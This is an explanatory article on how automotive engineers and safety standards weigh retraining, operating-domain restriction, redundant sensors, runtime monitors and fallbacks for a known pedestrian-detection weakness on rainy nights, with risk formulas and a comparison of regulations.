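# Choosing between retraining, domain restriction and runtime safeguards for a known perception weakness

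## The decision that follows a known weakness

Automated vehicles depend on learned perception models, programs trained on labelled examples to turn camera, radar or laser data into a list of nearby road users. Such a model can perform well on average and still fail badly under a particular condition. A weak slice is a subset of inputs that people can describe in words and on which a model performs much worse than on the rest.

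When engineers find a condition in which a perception model performs poorly, they have several options. They can retrain the model on more examples of the condition, or exclude it from the system's permitted operating conditions so that the vehicle no longer drives in it. They can also add a second kind of sensor or a component that checks the model while it runs, and they can arrange for a driver, a remote operator or an automatic manoeuvre to take over. These measures address different parts of the risk, so the right choice depends on the weakness. The same choice arises in medical imaging and aviation.

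### Pedestrians at night in rain

Suppose a car's camera model misses pedestrians far more often on rainy nights than at other times. Published tests have found similar weaknesses. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) took five object detectors trained only on clear daytime scenes and tested them on a second dataset of scenes in fog, rain, snow or darkness. YOLO11m, the best of the five in clear weather, found 55% of the annotated pedestrians in clear daylight, 42% in rain and 36% at night. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and also found significantly higher miss rates at night than by day.

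Mahin and colleagues did not test night and rain together, so the size of the combined effect is unknown. *ProvRain* (2025), a study of vehicle detection on rainy nights, lists several physical reasons to expect the combination to be worse than darkness alone: streaks and scattered light clutter the image, drops on the lens distort it, and rain can obscure the weak patterns of light that a night-time detector relies on.

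The 36% should be read with caution because part of the drop may come from the change of dataset. The two datasets differ in more than weather, and YOLO11m found only 45% of pedestrians even in fog, which hardly affected its results for cars. A production model would also have some night scenes in its training data.

A larger difficulty is deciding which pedestrians count, because a miss rate means little without a stated distance at which a miss matters. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, define the error rate of a slice as the share of its samples that the model gets wrong. In most of their experiments, they call a slice weak when that rate exceeds 1.5 times the overall average. Before searching for weak slices in pedestrian detectors, they removed people who take up few pixels,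 reasoning that most of them are far from the car and matter less for braking. One of their detectors, an older design called Faster R-CNN, then had an error rate of about 6% overall and 22% in its worst slice, which held 14% of the pedestrians. The Faster R-CNN of Mahin and colleagues missed 41% of pedestrians in clear daylight. The two experiments also differ in training data and scoring, but distant pedestrians probably account for much of that gap.

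In the example, engineers have already confirmed that darkness and rain cause the misses rather than just coincide with them. They used a test of the kind that Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) developed for lidar (laser ranging) in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*.

### From a gap in the model to a struck pedestrian

A known perception weakness can hurt someone even if nothing in the car breaks. Such cases fall under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a system's specification or performance. The international standard on the subject is ISO 21448, and *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) goes through its definitions term by term.

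The causal chain begins with a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in specification or performance. Here the gap is a detection rate that is too low on dark, wet streets, perhaps because the training data held few of them. A triggering condition, meaning a condition of the driving scene that sets off a hazardous system reaction, then exposes the gap. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, count the missed object as part of the triggering condition along with the weather, since without a pedestrian there is nothing to miss. The model outputs no box around the person, so the car keeps its speed when it should brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. Harm follows only if the pedestrian is in the car's path and cannot step back in time.

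Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although several of its other definitions depend on the term. They propose defining it as behaviour of the functionality that can lead to a hazard, where a hazard is any potential source of harm.

A single wrong output rarely matters. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image and finds her in the next, the car can brake slightly harder to make up for the lost braking. Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculated the effect of interrupted braking in one simple case, where a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and brakes gently from 117.5 metres away. Interruptions that total less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision. If they total more than 3.57 seconds, the impact can fall into the most severe of four injury classes. Those classes describe belted front-seat occupants of the moving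 car, so a pedestrian would be seriously injured at lower speeds.

A detector's miss rate per image differs from its miss rate per encounter. Suppose a detector misses 64% of pedestrians in each image, as YOLO11m did at night, and the car takes ten images a second. If successive images were independent, the detector would miss the same person for two full seconds about once in 7,500 encounters. But a dark coat or a wet lens stays the same from one image to the next, so the images are not independent and such misses could be far more common. *The missing link* (2021) addresses this with a safety-case template (a pattern for a structured argument that a system is safe) that separates the vehicle's dynamics from its perception and links the two through "hazardous misperception patterns".

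### Operating limits, monitors and fallbacks

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to operate, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, treats it as a subset of everything a vehicle could meet, and gives the simple example of a system that may drive only on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. Each ODD is specific to one system and changes with that system's sensors and design. Restricting the ODD means removing a condition from it, so that the system no longer operates in that condition.

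To enforce a restriction such as not driving in rain, something must detect during the trip that the car is about to leave its ODD or has already left it. A runtime monitor can do this. It is a component that watches the inputs, the model or its outputs in operation and rejects those it classes as unsafe. Other monitors don't check the weather but look for signs that the model itself is unreliable.

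A fallback takes over when the system must not continue. Standardland's published standards vocabulary defines it as the response of a person who takes over the driving, or of the automated system as it brings the car to a minimal risk condition. This condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it as where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. A car in a lay-by and a car in a live lane may both be stopped, but the one in the live lane may be in considerable danger.

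According to the vocabulary, a fallback starts when the car leaves its ODD or when a system failure affects the driving. On a strict reading, missing a pedestrian in night rain doesn't start one, because the car is inside its ODD and every part works as built. The car will keep driving without a fallback unless engineers remove night rain from the ODD or add a monitor that reacts to it.

### The risk of a slice

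The chain can be condensed into one product:

$$\text{slice risk} = \text{exposure} \times \text{miss rate} \times \text{probability of harm given a miss}$$

Exposure is how often the car meets a pedestrian at night in rain, for instance per thousand hours of driving. The miss rate is the share of those encounters in which the model loses the person for long enough to matter. Multiplying these two by the probability that such a miss ends in injury gives the rate of injuries from this weakness, which engineers can compare with the level of risk that a safety standard or regulator allows.

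An annex to ISO 21448 contains a similar product, and Putze and colleagues raise three objections to it that apply here as well. Each probability has to be conditional on everything before it in the chain. Several chains can lead to the same harm, so their risks have to be added up. And none of the factors is a fixed fact about the world, because the system's own behaviour influences all of them. Their more general version puts an upper bound on the probability of a harm $H$ by summing over every known combination of triggering condition $T$, hazardous behaviour $B$ and hazardous event $E$ (a hazard in a scene where it can do harm):

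$$P(H) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(H \mid E,B,T)$$

For a single slice, $P(T)$ corresponds to exposure and $P(B \mid T)$ to the miss rate, if a sustained miss always means a failure to brake. The remaining two terms together give the probability of harm given a miss.

Rain makes pedestrians harder to detect and also makes the road slippery, so a car that brakes late needs more distance to stop. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use road friction as an example of a condition that changes the harm without changing the camera image. An engineer who multiplies a miss rate from night rain by a probability of harm measured on dry roads will underestimate the risk.

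Each option works mainly on one factor.

| Option | Effect in the example | Factor it lowers | What can undo the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model finds more pedestrians in night rain | Miss rate | The improvement does not carry over from test images to the road |
| ODD restriction | The car does not drive at night in rain | Exposure | Rain begins in the middle of a trip |
| Redundant sensing | A second sensor supplies the pedestrian that the camera missed | Probability of harm given a miss | The second sensor fails in the same weather |
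| Runtime monitor | A separate component rejects unsafe inputs or outputs | Probability of harm given a miss | The alarm comes too late to act on |
| Fallback | A driver, remote operator or automatic stop takes over | Probability of harm given a miss | The handover or the stop creates a danger of its own |

Halving any one factor halves the risk, but the ways of doing so have very different drawbacks. Restriction, monitors and fallbacks all reduce availability, because they stop the system from handling some cases it would have handled correctly. Even a car whose detector misses most pedestrians in night rain would complete most trips in those conditions without incident, because on most of them nobody steps into the road. Retraining doesn't reduce availability, but it takes time, and the car needs some other protection until the new model is ready. Some risk remains whatever measures engineers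 choose.

### What the choice turns on

A rarer condition contributes less risk, and excluding it cancels fewer trips. A ban on driving in night rain might barely affect a service in a dry city, but it could take one in a rainy northern city off the road for much of the winter. Exposure also depends on what the vehicle does. Putze and colleagues note that a preference for motorway routes changes how often a car has a truck in front of it, and the same preference would change how often it meets a pedestrian.

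Severity depends mostly on speed and on who is hit. The braking calculation above suggests that a weakness can be acceptable in a slow vehicle but not in a fast one, because at low speed a late detection is more likely to leave enough time to stop.

Restriction and monitoring are available only if the car can recognise the condition in time. Darkness is easy to recognise. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, identifies night scenes from the image's average brightness and proportion of dark pixels, and a clock would work nearly as well. Other conditions on Hüger's list are harder to recognise on the road. Small or distant pedestrians are identified by the size of the box around them, and dense crowds by the number of people detected. These signals work well for checking whether a test set covers a condition, but during a drive the boxes would have to come from a detector, possibly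 the one that is failing. Confidence scores have a similar gap. Mahin and colleagues found that YOLO11m's scores matched its actual accuracy at night at least as closely as in clear weather, but a pedestrian without a box has no score.

A car may be able to recognise a condition but not avoid it. Nightfall is predictable, so an operator can end service before dusk. Rain is harder to predict, so a restriction on it needs a plan for cars already on the road when it starts. Some weaknesses involve situations that are part of ordinary driving. Pedestrians can step out from behind parked vehicles on any city route, so an ODD that excluded this situation would rule out the whole city.

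The last property is whether engineers can get data for the slice. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue for slices that follow the terms of the ODD partly because a developer who knows the weakness in words knows which images to collect, or which existing ones to weight more heavily in training. Collecting them can be slow. According to *NightSteps* (2026), a benchmark for predicting whether pedestrians will cross at night, the shortage of night-time datasets leaves it unclear how well existing prediction models work after dark. Test data are scarce too. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists one set of real foggy scenes with 101 images, and the night portion of the data that Mahin and colleagues used holds 487 images with 829 pedestrians, compared with 16,784 pedestrians in their clear-weather training set. Engineers who want to retrain need enough examples to teach the model, plus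 a separate set that the model has never processed to show that the repair worked. If they find only enough for training, they may improve the model without being able to prove it.

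## How safety standards treat each option

For a car with no broken parts, ISO 21448 provides the rule for deciding whether the estimated risk of a weakness is too high. It also lists the measures to choose from if the risk is too high. Other standards and laws cover the same measures, and a few set the order in which a manufacturer must consider them.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, has had two editions. The 2019 edition covered emergency braking and driver assistance up to Level 2, where the driver supervises at all times. ISO withdrew it after publishing the 2022 edition, which covers every level of automation and adds a clause on the period after release. In October 2025 ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision, and work on its successor has begun. The examples in the 2019 edition still help to explain the measures, because the 2022 edition keeps the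 measures under almost the same headings.

### When a known weakness needs action

Under the 2019 edition, a change may be necessary if a condition can lead to credible harm and the system's response to it is not acceptable. A hazardous behaviour needs no further attention if the people involved can generally control it or if nobody gets hurt. Missing a pedestrian at night in rain meets neither exemption. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the same check for harm in the 2022 edition, and adds that a manufacturer can't leave a hazard out of the analysis just because it arises outside the ODD.

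The response to the condition is then acceptable, without further improvement, only if two things hold:

1. The probability that the system causes a hazardous event is below the target value.
2. No scenario is systematically unacceptable for a specific vehicle.

The second requirement protects people whose high risk would not show in a fleet average. ISO's example is a particular structure that always makes an emergency braking system brake too hard. Most cars in the fleet never pass it, so the average probability is tiny, but a commuter who passes it daily experiences the hard braking every time. A night shuttle would raise the same problem if its camera failed whenever it rained at an unlit crossing on its route, and a good fleet average would not satisfy the requirement.

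In the 2022 edition, this step became clause 7.4, on the acceptability of the system's response to triggering conditions. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it ends in a decision on whether the manufacturer can achieve safety without modifying the function. If not, the process moves to the measures in clause 8, and the changed design is analysed again. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system with a learned detector, followed a draft of the standard. Its process returns to functional modification if the expected response to a triggering condition is unacceptable, if tests in known hazardous scenarios show too much risk, or if the risk remaining at the end is too high.

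### Where the target comes from

The standard contains no general figure for acceptable risk. ISO (2022) defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context under valid societal moral concepts, and leaves the manufacturer to derive an acceptance criterion from this. Betschinske and colleagues list the main ways of justifying one. A manufacturer can show that the system is at least as good as comparable existing systems, that it prevents more harm than it causes, or that it adds little to the risk of death people already face. It can also reduce risk until further reduction would cost more than is reasonable, a principle known as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable).

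They also reconstruct the standard's worked example, which concerns unjustified emergency braking. Such braking can cause the car behind to run into the braking car, so the system may not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between those collisions is

$$B = \frac{M}{A}$$

where $M$ is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and $A$ is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. Suppose a country's vehicles drive 600 billion km a year and have 150,000 such collisions. $B$ is then 4 million km. The example assumes that unjustified braking events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. On that assumption, a manufacturer needs about three times $B$, or 12 million km, of driving without a single event to be 95% confident that the system is good enough. The 4 million km are the acceptance criterion. The 12 million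 km are the validation target, meaning the value a test has to reach to argue that the criterion is met. The 2019 edition compared the probability of a hazardous event directly with a validation target, while the 2022 edition defines the two terms separately.

For missed pedestrians, the benchmark would have to come from collisions with pedestrians, and the distance would be harder to collect. If night rain makes up 2% of driving, ordinary test driving must cover fifty times the distance that a separate night-rain target requires. A manufacturer may count low exposure in its favour, but the 2022 edition requires the calculation to account for any statistical dependence between the triggering condition and the scenario in which someone can get hurt (*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, 2024). Rain may keep people indoors or make them run across the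 road, so multiplying the share of wet nights by the average number of pedestrians would give the wrong exposure.

The choice of benchmark can matter more than any of these calculations. If the manufacturer compares the system with human drivers over all driving, good performance by day can offset poor performance at night in rain. Under its principle of being at least as good overall, the 2019 edition explicitly lets a manufacturer release a system with a higher risk from one hazard if lower risks from other hazards make up for it. People who walk home from late shifts would then bear a risk that benefits others. A separate target for each slice would prevent this, but the standard does not require one, and its protection against systematically unacceptable scenarios applies to specific vehicles rather than to groups of pedestrians.

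The test also depends on the term "hazardous behaviour", which the standard does not define, as Putze and colleagues pointed out. Two manufacturers could disagree on whether braking half a second late is hazardous, and would then count different numbers of events against the same target. The 2022 edition partly remedies this by allowing an acceptance criterion to include physical parameters that define when a behaviour is hazardous.

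### The four families of measures

If the response to a condition is not acceptable, clause 8 lists four families of measures. Before choosing, the manufacturer must estimate how each measure would affect the intended function. This effect is the standard's equivalent of lost availability, but the 2019 edition sets no limit on it.

System modification is the broadest family. In the 2019 edition it includes better algorithms, better or relocated sensors, and sensors of a different type. It also includes detecting that a sensor is disturbed or that the car is leaving its ODD. Either detection must trigger a suitable response, such as a warning and reduced operation. Retraining, redundant sensing and most runtime monitors therefore all fall into this family.

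Functional restriction limits what the system may do, and the 2019 edition describes three degrees of it. A lane-keeping assistant can reduce its steering when it cannot clearly detect the lane. If low afternoon sun blinds the camera, the system can keep operating with restricted authority, using radar and other sensors. If a snowstorm blinds every perception sensor, the system prompts the driver to take over. Removing night rain from the ODD would be a restriction for a specific use case, like the lane-keeping example.

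Handing over authority means passing control to the driver to manage a critical situation. The 2019 edition requires that the transition be controllable and not add risk for the driver. Engineers can improve the controls and displays, or how the system warns and scales back.

The last family of measures addresses misuse that a manufacturer can foresee. It includes a clearer user manual, a better interface and a monitor that warns a driver who lets go of the steering wheel. Misuse matters for a perception weakness because many drivers trust an assistant more than they should. The 2022 edition describes a hands-free Level 2 motorway assistant that has known perception problems and that the driver must watch continuously. A driver who falls asleep is misusing the system, whether or not a cabin camera detects it. The standard therefore doesn't forbid a manufacturer from relying on a supervising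 driver to cover a known weakness, but it also makes the manufacturer responsible for addressing the risk that the driver falls asleep.

The families overlap. The snowstorm example is a restriction that ends in a handover, and the low-sun example works only because the car has a second kind of sensor and can detect when its camera is blinded. Engineers would need at least two families for almost any real weakness.

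ISO's 2022 edition also widens the definition of a fallback. Besides ODD exits and system failures, a fallback can follow the detection of a functional insufficiency or potentially hazardous behaviour. A missed pedestrian could therefore trigger a fallback inside the ODD, provided that something in the car detects the miss. At Level 3, a person who must be ready to take over carries out the fallback, and at Level 4 the system does. Level 5 means an unlimited ODD, so a manufacturer that excludes night rain no longer has a Level 5 system.

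### Does ISO 21448 rank the measures?

The 2019 edition does not appear to rank the measures. It lists them as measures that improvement "can include", and the first three lists are open-ended. In ISO's drafting rules, "can" expresses a possibility and "shall" a requirement. When the manufacturer updates the specification, it records improvements, restrictions, interface changes and misuse measures side by side. For a system that exceeds its performance limits, a table of examples lists three alternative responses: reduce performance and hand over to the driver, end the function gently, or keep it running in a degraded form.

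The clause does not require a manufacturer to exhaust system modification before turning to restriction. Its wording could suggest that modification ranks higher, because modification serves to "avoid or reduce" risk, while restriction serves to "reduce, or mitigate" it, which sounds weaker. However, removing a condition from the ODD can avoid a risk more completely than retraining can.

The 2022 edition keeps the families of measures in the same order, under the headings system modification, functional restrictions, handing over authority and addressing reasonably foreseeable misuse. Betschinske and colleagues summarise its rule as requiring appropriate modifications through better components, functional restrictions or other suitable measures, listed as alternatives. On this evidence, neither edition obliges a manufacturer to retrain before restricting the function. A manufacturer may combine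 the measures in any way that meets the acceptance criterion.

However, the criterion can indirectly favor one option over another. A manufacturer that justifies its target with ALARP has to weigh each further reduction in risk against the sacrifice it requires. If another month of data collection would halve the misses at modest cost, restricting the ODD just enough to reach a numerical target would not satisfy ALARP, although it would be enough if the target were only a number.

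### Standards for learned models and driverless products

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It applies to the learned component, so the vehicle's operating limits come from the vehicle-level analysis, which is also where the choice between restricting the car and repairing the model is made. One of the standard's main concerns is what it calls an output insufficiency, where a model gives a dangerous answer because of limits in its training or specification rather than a software bug, as with the missed pedestrian. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) reports interviews with industry professionals and researchers about the standard.

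For retraining, ISO/PAS 8800 adds obligations that cover the model's whole life, including the quality of its data. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld note that a late repair means collecting new data, retraining and verifying again, which takes far more time and money than rewriting code. They also argue that developers must plan protection against output insufficiencies early, because adding safety mechanisms to the architecture late puts the driver and other road users at risk. That favours planning monitors and fallbacks before anyone knows which slices will be weak.

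Practice lags behind ISO/PAS 8800. In twelve first-round interviews, the two authors found individual engineers who knew the specification but hardly any organisation with a formal way of conforming to it. Their sample is small, and the specification was only about two years old. They also overstate the gap it fills by suggesting that older standards predate the use of AI in cars. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 includes functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in its scope, though it has no equivalent framework for data and training.

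ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and validation of whole automated driving systems. Its predecessor, ISO/TR 4804, listed capabilities that such a system needs, including detecting when it is not achieving its specified performance (a monitor) and responding with a degraded mode (a fallback). Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 in which a similar amount of real-world driving is considered appropriate for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems. By contrast, the standard calculation gives test distances at higher automation levels that no manufacturer could drive. They reviewed the proposed ways to reduce the distance and found that all had missing steps and none could replace road testing entirely. A manufacturer that retrains its model for night rain therefore has no agreed, practical way to show from road driving alone that the risk has fallen below the target.

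UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that operate without human intervention, requires a safety case backed by evidence but lets the manufacturer choose the technology and the pass/fail criteria. It doesn't rank the options. For a weak slice, the manufacturer would have to argue that its training data cover the slice, or that the ODD excludes it and the vehicle can cope with leaving the ODD. Claims about a monitor or a second sensor also need evidence, including evidence that the cause of the original failure won't also make the backup fail. The manufacturer must also track measures of safety performance in service, which can reveal that an argument accepted at release no longer holds.

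### Type approval in UN and EU rules

A manufacturer that wants to sell a car in Europe needs type approval, an authority's confirmation that the vehicle design meets the legal requirements. These requirements are more specific than the standards, and some impose a restriction from the start.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane while the driver remains ready to take over. It limits them to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. The regulation therefore deals with pedestrians largely by restricting where the systems operate, but it also requires each system to avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks out in plain view, because people do end up on motorways after breakdowns and crashes.

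The regulation also requires the manufacturer to have strategies to detect weather that shortens the sensors' range and compensate for it. Its examples are preventing activation, handing control back to the driver and slowing down, and a system that sees poorly in night rain could use any of them. When the car must hand over, it asks the driver to take control and carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond within a set time. Retraining falls under a separate rule, UN Regulation No. 156, which requires manufacturers to have an approved process for software updates. The process includes checking whether an update affects systems that already have type approval, as a retrained pedestrian detector probably would.

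EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that drive themselves without a driver on standby. It requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria, derive validation targets from them and evaluate the residual risk for the ODD. It suggests an indicative overall criterion of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, but allows other methods that show an absence of unreasonable risk. By the same reasoning as in the braking example, showing that a system meets this criterion with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, equivalent to a thousand vehicles running day and night for more than three years. Because the criterion applies to the whole ODD, good performance elsewhere can again hide a weak slice. The regulation also requires the system to recognise the limits of its ODD and to bring the vehicle to a minimal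 risk condition when it cannot continue, so a restriction that exists only in the documentation would not be enough.

UN working groups have also drafted a regulation for automated driving systems in general. It relies mainly on a safety case and an audited safety management system, so it is closer to UL 4600 than to the detailed rules for lane keeping.

### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine-learning applications in 2024. The paper is guidance rather than law, and it applies to systems that assist people or share tasks with them. Its main requirement is learning assurance, which is evidence that the developer chose, prepared and used the data properly and that the model generalises to new data. The guidance covers models whose training finishes before they enter service, so retraining a model to fix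 a weakness produces a new version whose data and performance need assurance again.

EASA also requires a developer to define the ODD of the learned component separately from the aircraft's operating conditions. A runway-detection model might have an ODD defined by image brightness, viewing angle and distance. The system must monitor whether its inputs stay within the limits for which the developer has guaranteed its performance, and indicate any deviations to users. Standards for cars don't separate the model's limits from the vehicle's as explicitly, although a weak slice is usually a property of the model.

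EASA then adds a layer it calls safety risk mitigation, in which the developer decides whether the evidence is sufficient or whether a safeguard, such as an output monitor or a conventional backup system, is needed to reduce the remaining risk. In practice, engineers first build the best evidence they can for the model, then protect against what the evidence doesn't cover. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that begins to turn the guidance into rules and draws on the requirements of the EU AI Act.

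### Rules that set an order

Machinery safety has an explicit order. ISO 12100 applies to machines such as presses, robots and driverless forklift trucks, and requires designers to reduce risk by a three-step method:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes hazards or reduces risk by changing the design or operating characteristics of the machine, without guards or protective devices.
2. Safeguards and complementary protective measures, such as guards, interlocks and emergency stops.
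3. Information for use, such as warnings and instructions about the remaining risks.

The designer has to apply these in sequence. ISO 12100 gives the reason that a property built into the machine is likely to keep working, while even good safeguards can fail or be defeated, and people may not follow instructions. The same argument applies to cars, since a detector that finds the pedestrian doesn't depend on an alarm arriving in time or on the driver having read the manual.

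Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act has a similar structure for high-risk AI systems. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, they must then add mitigation and control measures for risks that they cannot eliminate. They must also provide information and, where appropriate, training for the organisations that use the system. The second step applies only to risks that remain after the first, although the article does not explicitly rank the steps. For medical products, the EU's Medical Device Regulation explicitly requires manufacturers to apply safe design, protective measures and safety information "in the following order of priority".

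Article 9(5) of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars. If it did, a manufacturer with a known night-rain weakness would have to explain, before relying on a monitor, why a better model was not feasible. For products under the EU's vehicle approval laws, the Act leaves most of its requirements to future vehicle legislation, in which the Commission must take them into account. Until such rules arrive, a manufacturer can still use an ISO 21448 argument that restricts driving in night rain and postpones retraining.

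A ranking that starts with design doesn't settle what cars already on the road should do while engineers retrain the model. The three steps are best read as describing the finished product. ISO 12100 and Article 9(5) both require the overall risk to be acceptable, so a manufacturer that works on the model while its cars keep missing pedestrians does not comply with either.

### Is an ODD restriction a safe design?

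Under a rule that puts design first, it matters whether a restriction counts as design or only as a limit on use. ISO 21448 appears to treat it as design. The 2022 edition defines a functional modification as a change to the functional specification, and it describes the ODD as the conditions for which the manufacturer has specified the system, so removing night rain from the ODD changes that specification. Retraining fits the definition less neatly, because engineers can replace a model without changing its functional specification.

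But changing the specification doesn't keep the car off a wet street. The 2022 edition treats a driver activating a system outside its ODD as misuse and as a possible triggering condition, whether or not the car can prevent the activation. The manufacturer still has to deal with the hazard, but in another part of the analysis. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that, for cars without a driver, limiting safety to defined conditions is inadequate because something, by default the vehicle itself, has to make sure the vehicle doesn't operate outside them.

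Under the three steps of ISO 12100, the classification of a domain restriction depends on how it is enforced. A sentence in the manual telling drivers not to use the system at night in rain is information for use, the last and weakest step. If the car measures darkness and rain and refuses to start the system, the restriction works like an interlock, which is a safeguard, and is only as reliable as those measurements. A restriction comes close to inherently safe design only if it depends on neither the driver's obedience nor a sensor. For example, a shuttle confined to a covered terminal can't encounter rain, and a vehicle whose motor can't exceed walking pace will do less harm in any weather.

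A robotaxi company's policy of sending its cars back to the depot at dusk is harder to classify. ISO 12100 separates the designer's measures from the user's, such as working procedures and supervision, and a timetable would normally be one of the user's. In a robotaxi service, the same company may design the car, run the fleet and set the timetable. The restriction could be very dependable, but it would rely on the company's procedures and on commercial pressure not changing them. A regulator who applied the design-first order strictly would therefore still have reason to ask why the company could not improve the model.

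The standards treat the five options as follows. ISO/TS 5083 is omitted because it applies alongside ISO 21448 to the whole driving system.

| Standard or law | Retraining | ODD restriction | Second sensor or monitor | Fallback | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | A system modification | A functional restriction; use outside the ODD still counts in the analysis | System modifications | A handover must itself be controllable | None |
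| ISO/PAS 8800 | New data, training and verification | Follows from the vehicle-level analysis | Plan safety mechanisms early | Follows from the vehicle-level analysis | Left to the vehicle level |
| UL 4600 | Evidence that the data cover the slice | Argue that the vehicle copes with leaving the ODD | Argue that one cause won't defeat both | Must work without a driver | None |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Assess the software update | No roads open to pedestrians; strategies for poor visibility | Detect reduced sensor range | Request to the driver, then an automatic manoeuvre | None |
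| EU 2022/1426 | Show that the residual risk is acceptable | The system must recognise the ODD limits | Needed to recognise those limits | Minimal risk condition | None |
| EASA guidance | Assurance for the new version | ODD for the learned component | Monitor the inputs; add protection if evidence is insufficient | Conventional backup is one possibility | Model evidence first, in effect |
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | First, as far as feasible | Depends on how the provider enforces it | Mitigation for what remains | Mitigation for what remains | Design, mitigation, information |
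| ISO 12100 | Closest to safe design | Safe design, safeguard or information, depending on enforcement | Safeguard | Safeguard or complementary measure | Design, safeguards, information |

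## The case for improving the model

Engineers who prefer improving a perception model to restricting its use apply the reasoning behind design-first safety rules such as ISO 12100. Of the five options, only improving the model lowers its miss rate. This addresses the cause of the danger and leaves fewer misses for the other measures to catch.

Improving the model also means the operator doesn't have to cancel any trips. It works even if the car can't recognise night rain, and this advantage matters most for conditions without clear boundaries. A ban on driving in rain doesn't cover a car whose lens is still wet after the rain has stopped, but a model that copes with wet lenses would probably do better then too.

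Slice-discovery methods search test results for weak slices automatically, and their developers often present retraining as the purpose of the search. Gannamaneni and colleagues call slices described in the terms of the ODD "actionable" because they can guide retraining. They criticise methods that group failures by their similarity inside a neural network, since a cluster without a clear description leaves developers unsure which images to collect. *HiBug2* (2025) finds weak slices in the test data and also predicts others that the data don't reveal but on which a model is likely to fail.

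Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has defended the same position. When a Texas school district asked it to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school because its cars kept passing stopped school buses, Waymo refused and relied on software updates. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that "the Waymo Driver is continuously improving".

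### Finding out why the model fails

The argument for improving the model holds only if the cause lies in the model or its training. The first check is whether the named condition causes the failures. Engineers have already confirmed this in the night-rain example, but slices found by an automatic search come without that confirmation.

Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, propose a cheap test on existing data. It starts with the ordinary gap between two sets of pedestrians, $X$ and $Y$, where $P$ is the model's score for one pedestrian:

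$$\Delta_{\text{con}} = \text{mean}\,P(X) - \text{mean}\,P(Y)$$

The test then pairs each pedestrian in the smaller set with the most similar one in the other, judged by properties such as distance, visibility and size. It drops pairs that differ too much and averages the gap over the remaining $n$ pairs:

$$\Delta_{\text{cf}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P(x_i) - P(y_i)\right]$$

If the performance gap between two sets of images shrinks greatly after accounting for their other differences, the condition that separates the sets is probably not the cause. Suppose pedestrians photographed on rainy nights also stand further away than those photographed by day. Part of the gap then comes from distance, and more pictures of rainy nights won't close that part. A test on 24,424 pedestrian records from a driving simulator found that a model did worse on some of the simulator's pedestrian figures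 than on others, but the figure itself was the reason in only some cases. A simulator can record every person's distance and visibility, but most real images come without this information.

Software can add the missing descriptions, but its mistakes blur the contrast between a slice and the rest. The slice-discovery paper by Gannamaneni and colleagues includes a correction:

$$e_S = \frac{e_C\,q + e_{\neg C}\,(p - 1)}{p + q - 1}$$

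Here $e_S$ is the true error rate in the slice, $e_C$ is the detector's error rate in images that the software labels as night rain, and $e_{\neg C}$ is its error rate in all other images. $p$ is the share of the first group that really shows night rain, and $q$ is the share of the second group that really doesn't. With observed error rates of 20% and 5%, $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.95$, the true rate is 24% in night rain and 4% elsewhere. The true rate is therefore six times as high in night rain, although the observed rates suggest four times. If engineers used the same software to collect training images, one in five would show something else. The formula assumes that the detector fails equally often whether or not the software labelled the image correctly. The paper found that this isn't always true, perhaps because a dark, blurred image is hard for both the detector and the software.

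Once engineers know that the condition matters, they still have to find out why. The simplest cause is too little training data. In that case the model does well on training images from the slice but badly on new ones, and its error on new images keeps falling as engineers add examples in stages.

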